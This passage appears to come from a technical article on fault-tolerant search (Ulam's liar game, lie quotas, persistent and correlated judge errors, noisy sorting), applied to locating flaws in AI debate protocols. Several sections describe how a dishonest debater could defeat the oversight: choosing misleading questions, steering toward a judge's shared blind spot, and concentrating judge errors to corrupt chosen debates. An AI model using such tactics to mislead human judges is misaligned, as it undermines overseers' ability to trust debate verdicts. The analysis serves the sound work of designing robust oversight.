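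Two different placements of lies for the same number always produce different sequences. At the first question where the placements differ, one of them gives the true answer and the other gives the false answer to the same question. Two different numbers must also produce different sequences, or the questioner could not tell them apart. Only 2^q sequences of q answers exist, so a plan can work only if

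n · (1 + q + C(q,2) + … + C(q,k)) ≤ 2^q.

*A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) traces this *counting bound* to the information theorist Elwyn Berlekamp, who also showed how to apply it mid-game. The candidates are the positions where the flaw could still be, and every answer contradicts some of them. If the flaw is at a candidate that i answers have contradicted, those i answers were lies, and the responder has at most k − i lies left. A candidate drops out once k + 1 answers have contradicted it.

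*Berlekamp's weight* for a candidate is the number of ways the remaining answers could contain at most k − i lies, where i is the number of answers that have already contradicted the candidate. With k = 1 and j questions left, a candidate that no answer has contradicted has weight j + 1, because the lie could be in any of the j remaining answers or in none of them. A candidate that one answer has contradicted has weight 1, because every remaining answer would have to be true.

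The weight left after a "yes" and the weight left after a "no" add up to the total weight before the question, because for each candidate the next answer is either true or a lie, and each way of placing the remaining lies belongs to exactly one of these cases. Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan (2004) prove this conservation law in *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies*. An adversary can therefore always give an answer that leaves at least half the weight. When no questions remain, every surviving candidate has weight 1, so the questioner can be sure of winning only if the total is at most 2^j whenever j questions are left. Good questions split the weight as evenly as possible, as in the weighted search for random error, where the weights were probabilities.

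### Eight steps and one wrong answer

Suppose an argument has eight steps, exactly one of which is flawed, and the judge may give one wrong answer. Five questions are too few to find the flawed step, because 8 × 6 = 48 is more than 2^5 = 32. The bound allows six, because 8 × 7 = 56 is less than 2^6 = 64.

In the following game the flaw is at step 3, and the judge answers the second question wrongly.

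| Is the flaw in … | Answer | Steps never contradicted | Steps contradicted once | Questions left | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 to 8 | none | 6 | 56 |
| steps 1 to 4? | yes | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 5 | 28 |
| steps 1 to 2? | yes (wrong) | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 | 12 |
| step 1? | no | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 7 |
| steps 1 to 2? | no | none | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| steps 1 to 2? | no | none | 3, 4 | 1 | 2 |
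| steps 1 to 3? | yes | none | 3 | 0 | 1 |

After the wrong answer, steps 3 and 4 remain candidates with a low weight. After the fourth answer, every remaining candidate contradicts one answer, so the judge must already have made the one allowed mistake, and the last two answers are certainly right. At this point, the procedure has not yet identified the wrong answer. It was the fourth answer if the flaw is at step 2, and the second if the flaw is at step 3 or 4.

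The game is harder if the judge gets the second question right. The answer "no" leaves steps 3 and 4 without contradictions and the other six steps with one each. The total weight is then 2 × 5 + 6 = 16, with four questions left. Since 2^4 = 16, the next question has to split the weight exactly in half. Asking about steps 1 to 3 splits it into 7 and 9, and asking about steps 1 to 4 splits it into 10 and 6. No other question about the first m steps does better. Asking whether the flaw is at one of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 splits it into 8 and 8, and the search can then finish within the four questions.

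Different opening questions don't remove the problem. If questions can only be about the first m steps, an eight-step argument takes seven questions, as many as asking each of the three ordinary halving questions until two answers agree. Finishing in six requires asking about scattered steps.

Even with a free choice of questions, the counting bound is sometimes slightly too low. For five steps and one wrong answer it allows five questions, because 5 × 6 = 30 is less than 32. But five steps can't be split into equal halves. The adversary can answer the first question so that three steps have no contradiction and two have one, which gives a weight of 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, above the limit of 16. Osthus and Watkinson's list of small cases gives six questions for five steps, the same as for eight.

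### A million steps

Searching the argument with 2^20 steps takes at least 25 answers if at most one is a lie, 29 if at most two are, and 33 if at most three are. Without lies, 20 answers would be enough. Each extra question doubles the number of possible answer sequences, and the extra questions together must leave room for every possible placement of the lies, including none. With at most one lie, 24 questions have 25 possible placements but leave room for only 2^4 = 16, while 25 questions have 26 and leave room for 32. With at most two, 28 questions have 407 placements and room for 256, while 29 have 436 and room for 512. With at most three, 32 questions have 5,489 placements and room for 4,096, while 33 have 6,018 and room for 8,192.

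All three numbers are attainable if the questioner may ask about any set of positions. *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies*, by Auletta, Negro and Parlati, credits the one-lie solution to Pelc, the two-lie solution to Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc, and the three-lie solution to Negro and Sereno. Its own strategy for four lies takes 37 questions, again the fewest the counting bound permits for 2^20 positions. *The solution of a problem of Ulam on searching with lies*, by Hill, Karim and Berlekamp (1998), solves the 2^20 case for every number of lies.

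Osthus and Watkinson give a short strategy for one lie. Each step gets a number from 0 to 1,048,575, written as 20 binary digits. The first 20 questions ask for the digits of the flawed step's number. The answers spell out a number that is either correct or, if one answer was a lie, wrong in exactly one digit. That leaves 21 candidates, the number itself and the 20 that differ from it in one digit, and five questions to choose among them.

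With five questions left, the leading candidate has weight 6 and each rival has weight 1, for a total of 26, within the limit of 32. The judge is next asked whether the flaw is at the leading candidate or one of 11 chosen rivals. If the judge says no, the leading candidate has its first contradiction and the other nine rivals remain. Whichever of these ten candidates is correct, the judge has already used the lie, so four ordinary halving questions are enough to find the flaw. If the judge says yes, the leading candidate and the 11 chosen rivals remain, with a total weight of 5 + 11 = 16 and four questions left. The next question covers the leading candidate and four of those rivals, and so on.

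When k = 1, the questions don't have to depend on earlier answers. Theorem of the Day describes a scheme of seven fixed questions that finds one of 16 numbers even if one answer is a lie. The first four answers give the number's binary digits, and the pattern of all seven shows which answer, if any, was the lie. Marini and Montagna point out that the game with fixed questions is the same problem as designing an error-correcting code, which adds spare digits to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. The Hamming code, a standard example, needs five spare digits for a 20-digit message, so 25 people could answer the 25 questions at the same time.

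Repeating each question takes more answers. DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani (2023), in *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle*, analyse this method for sorting objects into groups, but their argument works for any procedure. Each question is asked until k + 1 answers agree. Those answers must be right, because the responder can lie at most k times. The outvoted answers are all lies, so there are at most k of them in the whole search. A procedure of Q questions therefore takes at most (k + 1)Q + k answers. With Q = 20, that is 41, 62 and 83 answers for one, two and three lies. Even a perfect judge would have to give 40, 60 or 80 answers under this method.

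### Why each lie costs so little

Repetition adds about k log n answers because it protects every answer separately, although at most k of them can be wrong. A better search only has to identify the wrong answers. Identifying one wrong answer among q takes log q bits, and identifying k takes at most about k log q. When k is small, q is not much larger than log n, so k lies add roughly k log log n questions. For 2^20 steps, log log n is log 20, or about 4.3, which fits the four or five questions that each lie added above.

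The difference grows with the length of the argument. If the argument has 2^40 steps (about a trillion) instead of 2^20, the error-free search takes 40 questions instead of 20. The best search with one lie takes 46 instead of 25, so the lie adds six questions rather than five. Repetition takes up to 81 questions for the longer argument.

Joel Spencer proved in 1992 that the counting bound is nearly exact for any fixed k. In the form that Ellis and colleagues give, let F be the largest number of candidates that q questions can handle with k lies. There is a constant C, which depends on k but not on q, such that for all sufficiently large q,

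2^q / (1 + q + … + C(q,k)) − C ≤ F ≤ 2^q / (1 + q + … + C(q,k)).

The upper limit is the counting bound. To get within a constant of it, the questioner groups the candidates by how many contradictions they have and puts half of each group into the question. Groups of odd size don't divide evenly, so the two possible answers leave slightly different weights. Candidates with k contradictions weigh only 1 each, so Spencer calls them pennies, and moving a few from one side to the other balances the question exactly. The strategy works if there are enough pennies, and a long list of candidates soon produces enough. The five-step example had none available for the first question.

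### Asking only about the first m steps

Judge-guided halving allows only questions of the form "is the flaw in the first m steps?" Rivest, Meyer and colleagues proved in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures* (1980) that this restriction adds at most k questions.

They start with a continuous version, in which the hidden number can be any point between 0 and 1 and the questioner asks whether it is at most c. As c moves from 0 to 1, the weight left by a "yes" rises continuously and the weight left by a "no" falls, so some c always splits the weight exactly in half. After q such questions, the points that remain possible have a total length of (1 + q + … + C(q,k))/2^q in the worst case, and no other kind of question can guarantee less.

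These points may lie in several separate pieces, so they may belong to different steps even if the pieces' total length is below 1/n. Rivest and colleagues show that k more comparisons, each placed in a gap between two pieces, always reduce them to one piece. This gives the following figures for 2^20 steps.

| Wrong answers allowed | Best search with any yes-or-no questions | Comparisons only | Repeat until k + 1 answers agree |
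|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | at most 26 | up to 41 |
| 2 | 29 | at most 31 | up to 62 |
| 3 | 33 | at most 36 | up to 83 |
| 4 | 37 | at most 41 | up to 104 |

For general n, comparisons take log n + k log log n questions plus a term of order k log k. Long later proved in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (1992) that the same algorithm needs at most a constant times (log n + k) questions. This bound is much better when k is large, because there are at most (2.72 q/k)^k ways to place k lies among q answers. If a tenth of the answers are lies, specifying their places takes fewer than five bits per lie, however many answers there are.

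Plain comparisons don't reach the counting bound even with one lie, but slightly richer questions can close the gap. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) covers questions about one or more stretches of the list, such as "is the flaw between steps 300 and 500?". For long enough lists, one stretch per question is enough to reach the bound with one lie, two stretches with two lies, and four with three.

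Rivest and colleagues also consider a responder who can lie in only one direction. In a debate, this could be a judge who sometimes overlooks a flaw but never objects to a sound stretch of argument. The number of questions is still log n + k log log n, up to a term of order k log k. So even though every objection from such a judge is reliable, the number of questions saved stays bounded as the argument gets longer.

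### From the game to a debate

If a debate ends at one leaf question, asking it until k + 1 answers agree takes at most 2k + 1 answers, or seven for k = 3. This bound depends on k counting every wrong answer, as it does in the game, where a responder who tells the same lie three times has used up three lies. DePavia and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly, because they have in mind experiments whose results can change when repeated.

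If k counted misjudged questions rather than wrong answers, it would be 1 for a judge who always gets the same single question wrong. If the debate ended at that question, the judge's first two answers would agree and the procedure would accept the wrong answer. Judge-guided halving has the same weakness even though it varies its questions. If the judge can't see what is wrong with step 700,000, every stretch that contains it looks sound, and each question about such a stretch uses up another lie. The number of queries a search needs depends heavily on the form the errors take. In *Robust and adaptive search*, Disser and Kratsch study both wrong answers and lists that are partly out of order, and the best possible number of queries ranges from log n plus a multiple of k in some settings to the order of √(nk) in others. For n = 2^20, √n is 1,024.

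A human judge would also find it hard to answer some of the questions that the questioner is free to ask. One question in the 25-question strategy amounts to "is the flaw at an odd-numbered step?", which a person could answer only by checking half a million separate steps. Comparisons are more natural, but they require the judge to vouch for very long stretches of steps. If the judge can examine at most s steps at a time, an adversary can keep saying that the flaw is elsewhere. Each of these answers contradicts at most s candidates, and the search can't end until every candidate but one has been contradicted k + 1 times. The search therefore needs at least (k + 1)(n − 1)/s answers.

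For 2^20 steps and k = 3, that is about 4,200 answers with s = 1,000 and about 4.2 million with s = 1. Here each extra lie adds n/s answers instead of four. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) studies this version of the game and gives a lower bound and a strategy that needs at most 2k + 1 questions more than that bound.

If a hybrid protocol lets a debater pick m at each level and has the judge say which side the flaw is on, a dishonest debater would pick points close to the end of the argument, where the adversary can give whichever answer it needs while contradicting almost no candidates. The k log log n term applies only if the procedure or an honest debater can choose questions that divide the weight evenly and return to stretches that an earlier answer seemed to rule out.

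The aim also differs, because the questioner in the game knows that there is a hidden number and wants to find it, while a debate has to establish whether the claim is true. An extra position after the last step can represent the possibility that there is no flaw. With one lie, 25 questions can handle up to about 1.29 million positions, so the extra position doesn't require another question.

When an argument has several flaws, questions about the first m steps still lead to the earliest one, but questions about scattered steps no longer work. With flaws at steps 6 and 9, for example, both the even-numbered and the odd-numbered steps contain a flaw, so the answers don't give the digits of a single number. Marini and Montagna describe a related game called *guessing secrets*, in which the responder has several hidden items and may choose a different one to answer truthfully about each time.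 Similarly, a judge who notices different flaws in different rounds can confuse a search without making a mistake. Asking about the earliest flaw restores a unique correct answer, but the judge then has to know which flaw is the earliest.

If the argument has some redundancy, one flaw may not decide the verdict, and the procedure has to judge many items instead of locating one. Handling lies usually takes more extra steps in such tasks. For example, finding both the largest and the smallest of n items by comparing pairs takes about 1.5n comparisons without lies. Pálvölgyi proved in *Lower bounds for finding the maximum and minimum elements with k lies* that with a fixed number k of lies it takes at least (k + 1.5)n comparisons, up to a term of order k. For a million items, each lie adds about a million comparisons to this minimum.

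The right choice of k, the number of wrong answers the search can survive, depends on how often the judge is wrong. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time, independently at each answer, makes more than three mistakes in 33 answers only about three times in 10,000, so k = 3 is a safe choice. For a judge who is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of more than three mistakes is 42%. Raising k lengthens the search and gives the judge more opportunities to go wrong, so k has to be large enough for the number of answers the longer search requires.

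## A fixed fraction of wrong answers placed by an adversary

A judge who makes three mistakes in 33 answers will probably make about 30 in 330, so a fixed number k of wrong answers suits short searches better than long ones. The alternative is to let the adversary falsify a fraction r of the answers the judge actually gives, not of all the questions anyone might ask. The number of wrong answers allowed then grows with the length of the search. Extra questions don't always help, because they also allow more wrong answers, and if r is too high, no number of questions is enough.

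Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, proved that the critical value of r depends on whether the limit holds throughout the search or only for the total, and on whether the adversary sees the questions one at a time or all at once.

| Rule | What the adversary may do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every-moment rule | Falsify at most ri of the first i answers, for every i | 1/2 |
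| Total quota | Falsify at most rq of all q answers, at any point | 1/3 |
| Batch | The same total quota, but the adversary sees all q questions before giving the first answer | 1/4 |

Below each threshold, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n. Above it, the adversary wins however long the search is, unless there are very few candidates. *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) also covers the thresholds themselves. The adversary wins at 1/2 if there are at least three candidates, and at 1/3 if there are at least five. At 1/4 the questioner can still win, but only with a number of questions proportional to n, which for 2^20 steps is comparable to checking every step.

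### Where the three limits come from

No rule can guarantee finding the flaw if half of the answers can be wrong. If the flaw could be at either of two steps, the adversary can answer k questions as if it were at the first step and the next k as if it were at the second. After these 2k questions, exactly half of the answers are consistent with the flaw being at each step. Pálvölgyi uses this argument to show that every search problem with k lies takes at least 2k + 1 questions.

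Under the every-moment rule, the adversary can't save its lies for the second half, so it alternates. The first answer has to be true, because half of one answer rounds down to no lies. But if there are three candidates, some answer to the first question fits at least two of them. The adversary gives that answer, then sides with each of the two in turn whenever a question separates them. If every later question does, the two candidates have 0 and 1 contradictions after two answers, 1 and 1 after three, and 2 and 1 after four, and neither count ever exceeds the limit.

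The limit of one third goes back to Berlekamp's *Block coding with noiseless feedback* (1964), which studies a sender who transmits a message over an unreliable line and learns after each bit what the receiver got. This is the same problem as a search with lies, with the judge as the sender and the next question as the feedback. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) restates the proof, in which the adversary keeps three candidates possible.

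Suppose a judge-guided search for a flaw among 2^20 steps has 30 questions, and up to ten answers may be wrong. The adversary picks steps 200,000 (A), 500,000 (B) and 800,000 (C) as candidates for the flaw's location. It gives every question the answer that fits at least two of the three, so each answer contradicts at most one of them. When asked whether the flaw is in the first 300,000 steps, it says no, which contradicts only A. When asked about the first 600,000 steps, it says yes, which contradicts only C. The adversary continues until one candidate has eleven contradictions, which rules it out, and another has ten. Then it answers every remaining question as if the flaw were at the candidate with ten.

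| Questions | Answers fit | Contradictions of A | Contradictions of B | Contradictions of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 21 | B | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 22 to 30 | A | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Both A and B survive. We can't tell from the answers whether the judge was wrong ten times in the first 21, or right 21 times in a row and then wrong nine times in a row.

Cleverer questions don't help. With K lies allowed, the first phase ends when one candidate has K + 1 contradictions and another has K. That takes at least 2K + 1 questions, plus one for each contradiction of the third candidate. So with at most 3K + 1 questions in total, the third candidate finishes with at most K contradictions, whatever the questions were. For K = 10, even three candidates take 32 questions.

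This attack fails under the every-moment rule because A collects ten contradictions within 21 answers, and a limit of one third would allow only seven by then.

Once the q questions in a batch are fixed, each candidate corresponds to a string of q correct answers. If two candidates' strings differ in D places, the adversary can answer truthfully where they agree and give half of the remaining answers to match each candidate, which takes only D/2 lies. Since the adversary can tell rq lies, the questioner needs every pair of strings to differ in more than 2rq places. The *Plotkin bound* limits how far apart the strings in a large set can all be. With 1,000 candidates, there are 499,500 pairs. A question that divides the candidates into two groups of 500 separates 250,000 of those pairs, and any other division separates fewer. On average, a pair therefore differs on at most 50.05% of the questions,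 so at least one pair differs on no more than that, and the adversary can make that pair indistinguishable by falsifying about a quarter of the answers. At r = 0.26, roughly 26 candidates are too many for any long batch.

A questioner that can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers isn't subject to this bound, because it doesn't have to distinguish every pair of candidates throughout the search. Once the early answers have left only two candidates, every remaining question can distinguish between those two.

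### Searching below the limits

Spencer and Winkler's strategy for the total quota follows from the adversary's. According to Gupta and colleagues, it ranks the candidates by their number of contradictions and asks whether the flaw is at one of the odd-numbered candidates in the ranking. After the opening questions have reduced the number of candidates, the three lowest tallies together rise by about one per question. When the third candidate is eliminated, the last two are adjacent in the ranking, so every further question separates them and their combined tally keeps rising by one. If we count the third tally only up to the quota, rq, the three tallies sum to about q by the end. The true position and the third candidate account for at most rq each, which leaves the second candidate with at least (1 − 2r)q. If r is below 1/3, this exceeds the quota, and only the true position survives.

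A person could hardly answer questions about odd-numbered candidates. Dhagat and colleagues give a method that asks only about blocks, such as "is the flaw in steps 524,289 to 786,432?" The procedure keeps a block that it trusts and asks about its left half. If the judge says no, it asks about the right half. If the judge says no again, these two answers and the one that led into the block can't all be true, so the procedure discards all three and returns to the larger block. Each discarded triple contains at least one lie, so lies waste at most three questions each. The remaining (1 − 3r)q questions make progress at a cost of at most two per halving. The search needs about

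(2 log n + 1) / (1 − 3r)

questions. For 2^20 steps, that is 59 at r = 0.1 and 410 at r = 0.3.

The best possible cost is also known for long searches. Wu and Wagner, in *A Practical Coding Scheme for the BSC with Feedback*, give it as a rate, the number of bits of the flaw's position that each answer supplies:

- 1 − H(r), if r is at most (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191;
- 0.694 · (1 − 3r), if r is between 0.191 and 1/3.

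The number 0.694 is the logarithm of the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. The first formula is the rate for independent random error with p = r, so up to an error rate of about 19%, a long search needs no more questions when an adversary chooses the worst moments to lie than when errors are random. Berlekamp proved that no search can beat these rates and found searches that reach them for error rates of 0.191 and above. Zigangirov found searches that reach them for lower error rates in 1976. The result requires that questions be asked one after another and that the searcher be free to ask any yes-or-no question. It gives only the leading term as n grows.

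The counting bound helps explain the first formula. There are about 2^(H(r)q) ways to place rq lies among q answers. Random errors at rate r already produce about that many typical patterns, so a search that tolerates them uses nearly enough answers to allow for every pattern an adversary could choose. When r is closer to 1/3, the three-candidate attack limits the search in a way the counting bound doesn't account for, and the search's rate falls linearly to zero.

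The *rubber method*, by Ahlswede, Deppe and Lebedev, reaches the rate at 0.191 and shows where the factor 1 − 3r comes from. Each step gets a label of 1s and 0s that never has two 0s in a row. The procedure asks whether the flawed step's label begins with the symbols found so far followed by a 1. A yes adds a 1, and a no adds a 0. If the symbols found so far are wrong, the correct answer is always no. So when two 0s appear in a row, the procedure deletes them and the symbol before them. A false yes takes two true "no"s to remove. A false no can make the procedure delete correct symbols, which it then has to ask for again. Either way, one lie uses up three answers. Labels of 29 symbols are enough for 2^20 steps, so the search succeeds if at least 29 answers remain after subtracting three for every lie. That takes about 41 questions at r = 0.1 and 290 at r = 0.3.

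Like a fixed k, the quota must be set with some margin above the judge's average error rate. In a search of 29 questions, a judge with a random 10% chance of answering each question wrong will exceed a 10% quota more than half the time.

### What comparisons cost

To find a flaw among 2^20 steps despite k wrong answers, the judge can be asked each of the 20 ordinary halving questions until k + 1 answers agree. This takes up to 20(k + 1) + k questions. Since that is more than 21k, the method can't survive a total quota of 1/21 (4.8%) or more, however long it runs. Dhagat and colleagues prove that no method does better if the judge can answer only questions about the binary digits of the flaw's position.

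Comparisons ("is the flaw in the first m steps?") work much better if the procedure can return to earlier comparisons. Dhagat and colleagues proved that comparisons then work for every total quota r below 1/3, with at most about 8 log n/(1 − 3r)² questions. Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues reduced this to 4 ln n/(1 − 3r)², about a third as many, in *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (2018). Here ln is the natural logarithm. The following figures are for 2^20 steps under a total quota.

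| What the judge can answer | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes-or-no question (leading term) | 38 | 72 | 288 |
| "Is the flaw in this block?" (upper bound) | 59 | 103 | 410 |
| "Is the flaw in the first m steps?" (upper bound) | 113 | 346 | 5,545 |
| "Is the flaw before, at or after step m?" (upper bound) | 38 | 72 | 168 |

Halving the distance between r and 1/3 doubles the numbers in the first two rows near the threshold and quadruples those in the third.

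The last row describes a different game, in which the judge answers "before", "at" or "after". Dereniowski and colleagues show that log n/(1 − H(r)) questions of this kind are enough for any total quota below 1/2. The "at" answer defeats the three-candidate attack because the adversary can no longer contradict only one candidate at a time. If the procedure asks about the middle candidate, "before" contradicts the middle and last candidates, "after" contradicts the first and middle, and "at" contradicts the first and last. In a debate, the judge would have to recognise the flawed step when the search lands on it, as well as judge the stretches on either side.

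Comparisons work very badly as a batch. There are only n − 1 different comparisons for n steps, so at least one appears in the batch at most q/(n − 1) times. The adversary splits its answers to that comparison evenly and answers all others truthfully, which leaves the steps on either side of the cut equally plausible. Dhagat and colleagues conclude that a batch of comparisons works only for lists of up to about 1/(2r) steps, which is about 50 when r = 1%.

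*Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors*, by Aslam and Dhagat, showed that under the every-moment rule, order log n questions are enough for every r below 1/2 if the questioner can ask any yes-or-no question. With comparisons, their procedure runs an ordinary halving search and repeats each question until one half of the candidates has more contradictions than the rule allows. That allowance grows as the answers accumulate. With r = 0.25 and 30 consistent answers so far, the next question needs more than ten new answers on one side, which takes the total past 40. Each halving therefore multiplies the total by about 1/(1 − r), so 20 halvings multiply it by about 315 at r = 0.25 and 27,000 at r = 0.4.

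Dereniowski and colleagues avoid this growth, building on ideas from Borgstrom and Kosaraju's *Comparison-based search in the presence of errors* (1993). Their search needs a number of comparisons proportional to (log n)/ε⁴, where r = (1 − ε)/2. It first reduces the candidates to a short list whose length depends on ε but not on n, then repeats questions as Aslam and Dhagat do. The bound still rises steeply as r approaches 1/2, since halving ε multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 under random error.

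### Quotas in one debate and over many

In a debate that ends at one leaf question, the judges only decide whether the leaf is right or wrong, so a majority vote is correct whenever fewer than half of their answers are wrong. This holds whether they answer in turn or all at once. The limits of 1/3 and 1/4 matter for protocols such as judge-guided halving, where the answers steer a search.

In those protocols, asking all the questions in one batch would let many people answer different questions at the same time. But a dishonest debater who knows the whole list of questions in advance can build the argument around it, which lowers the tolerable fraction of wrong answers from 1/3 to 1/4. Asking the questions in a few successive batches recovers most of the difference. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any margin ε, some fixed number of batches can tolerate a fraction 1/3 − ε of wrong answers,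 however long the list of candidates is. The number of batches has to grow as ε shrinks, and no fixed number reaches 1/3.

The every-moment rule has the highest threshold, but it is hard to justify for a human judge. With r = 0.1, the first lie can come only at the tenth answer, and even with r = 0.49, the first two answers must be true. A person's early answers carry no such guarantee, and people may well make more mistakes before getting used to the material. In judge-guided halving, the first question is also one of the hardest, since it covers half of the argument. The total quota, with its limit of 1/3, is a safer model for a single debate.

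A quota on wrong answers guarantees much less when it applies to a whole training run instead of a single debate. Suppose a run has 1,000 debates, each with a 33-question search that survives three wrong answers, and the judges are wrong in at most 1% of all answers. That allows 330 wrong answers, which would do no harm if spread evenly. But an adversary could put four in the same debate, and surviving four in a search over 2^20 steps takes 37 questions. If the dishonest debater puts each flaw where the search will miss it, 330 wrong answers are enough to corrupt 82 debates.

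Longer searches reduce this number only up to a point. Lies in about a third of the answers can defeat any search, so an adversary with a run-wide quota of r can win a share of about 3r of the debates under any procedure. With a 1% quota, that is 30 out of 1,000. For debates that end at one leaf, repetition increases the number of wrong verdicts. With one answer per debate, the quota allows ten wrong answers and therefore ten wrong verdicts. With a majority of five, the run has 5,000 answers and the quota allows 50 wrong ones. Three wrong answers reverse a verdict, so the adversary can corrupt 16 debates.

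Applying the every-moment rule across the run doesn't prevent this, because the allowance for wrong answers accumulates when it isn't used. After 100 debates without a mistake, a 1% limit allows all 33 answers in the next debate to be wrong. An adversary could wait for a debate where winning matters. The same pattern can arise without an adversary if the judges are excellent on most subjects but poor on one. A random sample of answers from the run would estimate the overall error rate but could easily miss a few debates in which nearly every answer was wrong. To use the 1/3 threshold, a developer needs evidence about the error rate within each debate.

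## Questions that are misjudged every time they are asked

The limits in the last three sections apply to the number of wrong answers, not the number of misjudged questions. The two numbers are equal only if no question comes up twice.

Under *persistent error*, a judge who misjudges a question misjudges it the same way every time, so one misjudged question can produce any number of wrong answers. Suppose the judge in the OpenAI debate about primes believes that 1 is a prime number. The dishonest debater, who claims one prime too many, then only has to steer the argument to the numbers from 1 to 5 and claim that four of them are prime. The judge will agree every time, so repeating the question adds no information.

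Persistent error also breaks searches that return to earlier questions. In the search through eight steps, the flaw was at step 3, and the judge wrongly said it was in steps 1 to 2. The search recovered because the judge answered the same question correctly the next two times. If the judge repeats the wrong answer instead, steps 3 and 4 have two contradictions each, so the search discards them and ends at step 2.

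A scheme that never repeats a question doesn't have this weakness. The seven fixed questions that find one of 16 numbers are all different, so one misjudged question produces only one wrong answer, which the scheme can correct. If 2k + 1 different questions would each settle a debate and the judge misjudges at most k of them, the majority is right. The hard part is finding questions that don't depend on the same belief, because a judge who is wrong about that belief may misjudge all 2k + 1.

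### Nine judges with the same blind spots

The obvious alternative to asking the same person again is to ask several people. Suppose nine judges vote on each question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.09% of questions.

Now suppose that everyone misjudges the same 8% of questions. The majority is then wrong at least 8% of the time, however many judges vote. For each judge's overall error rate to be 10%, each must also be wrong on about 2.2% of the remaining questions, and voting removes almost all of those errors. Nine judges therefore reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 8%. Testing the judges one at a time doesn't reveal the difference between this panel and the first, because every judge in both is wrong 10% of the time. The panels differ in how often all nine judges are wrong together, which is on one question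 in a billion in the first panel and on 8% of questions in the second.

Each question has its own error rate, the chance that a randomly chosen judge gets it wrong. Adding judges removes random error but not persistent error, because as the panel grows, the majority becomes reliably right on questions with an error rate below one half and reliably wrong on those with a rate above it.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a version of this that also covers estimates of quantities, with the median in place of the majority. They assume only that judges tend to be competent, meaning that an accuracy of 1/2 + ε is at least as probable as one of 1/2 − ε, for every ε. They don't assume that judges are always better than chance, because shared evidence can mislead everyone at once. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their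 reliability typically stays below a ceiling short of 100%. According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), shared causes of error create such a ceiling exactly when they can push the judges below chance.

A common summary of the overlap is the number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the panel with the shared 8%, φ is 0.78, so the nine judges are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. This number is useful as a warning, but it doesn't determine how well a larger panel would do. In both of the following panels, each judge is wrong 10% of the time and φ is 1/3.

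- Panel A finds a quarter of the questions hard. On those, each judge is independently wrong 40% of the time, and on the rest nobody is ever wrong.
- Panel B has a blind spot. Everyone is wrong on 3.6% of the questions, and on the rest each judge is independently wrong 6.7% of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, panel A | Majority wrong, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 3.6% |
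| 101 | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.6% |

With nine judges, panel A looks worse. But its errors are ones that more judges can fix.

A shared source of information can create a blind spot by itself. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a 1989 proof that one highly influential source can limit the accuracy of a group of any size. Suppose the source is wrong 10% of the time, and each judge follows it with probability r and otherwise decides alone, with a 10% error rate. If r is above 4/9, each judge is more likely wrong than right whenever the source is wrong, so a large panel is wrong 10% of the time. In a debate, all the judges read the same transcript, and one of the two debaters who wrote it may be trying to mislead them.

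### Sorting without asking twice

Answers to other questions can sometimes make up for a wrong answer that repeating the question won't fix. The best-studied case is sorting. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) assumes that n items have a true order and that each pair's comparison is wrong with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Comparing a pair again gives the same result. In one of the paper's examples, a group of experts ranks items by importance, and only one expert compares any given pair.

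No method can reliably recover the exact order. For example, only a direct comparison can show which of the items that belong in places 500 and 501 is ahead, and that comparison is wrong with probability p. Every other item is above both or below both, so comparisons with it don't help.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2017), in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors*, extend this argument to items that are d places apart. Exchanging two such items changes the correct answers to 2d − 1 comparisons: two for each of the d − 1 items in between, and one for the pair itself. Wrong answers to those comparisons can therefore make the true order look exactly like the exchanged one. It follows that any method puts the two items in the wrong order with probability at least

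½ · (p/(1 − p))^(2d − 1).

With p = 0.1, this is 5.6% for neighbours and 0.07% for items two places apart. For 2^20 items, even the best method leaves at least 29,000 neighbouring pairs in the wrong order on average.

It is still possible to recover an approximate order. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If all pairs have the same error rate, this order also makes the observed answers most probable. With high probability, every item ends up within a constant times log n places of its correct position, and the displacements add up to at most a constant times n.

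The logarithm comes from the same calculation as for majority votes. Moving one item m places changes its order relative to m others, so the move can look like an improvement only if at least half of those m comparisons are wrong. With p = 0.1, the probability of that is at most 0.6^m. For a million items, a misleading move of this kind becomes unlikely to exist anywhere in the list once m is much above 27. (The full proof also has to deal with many items moving together.)

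This method needs only on the order of n log n comparisons, but the known bound on its running time is far too large to be practical. According to *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025), the original analysis bounds the running time by n to a power of roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)^4. At p = 0.1, the exponent is about 270,000.

Later methods, such as *Window Sort* from the 2017 paper, are practical. *Window Sort* compares each item with those in a wide window on either side, re-ranks the items by number of wins, then halves the window and repeats. The following figures come from 100 simulated lists of 16,384 items for each error rate.

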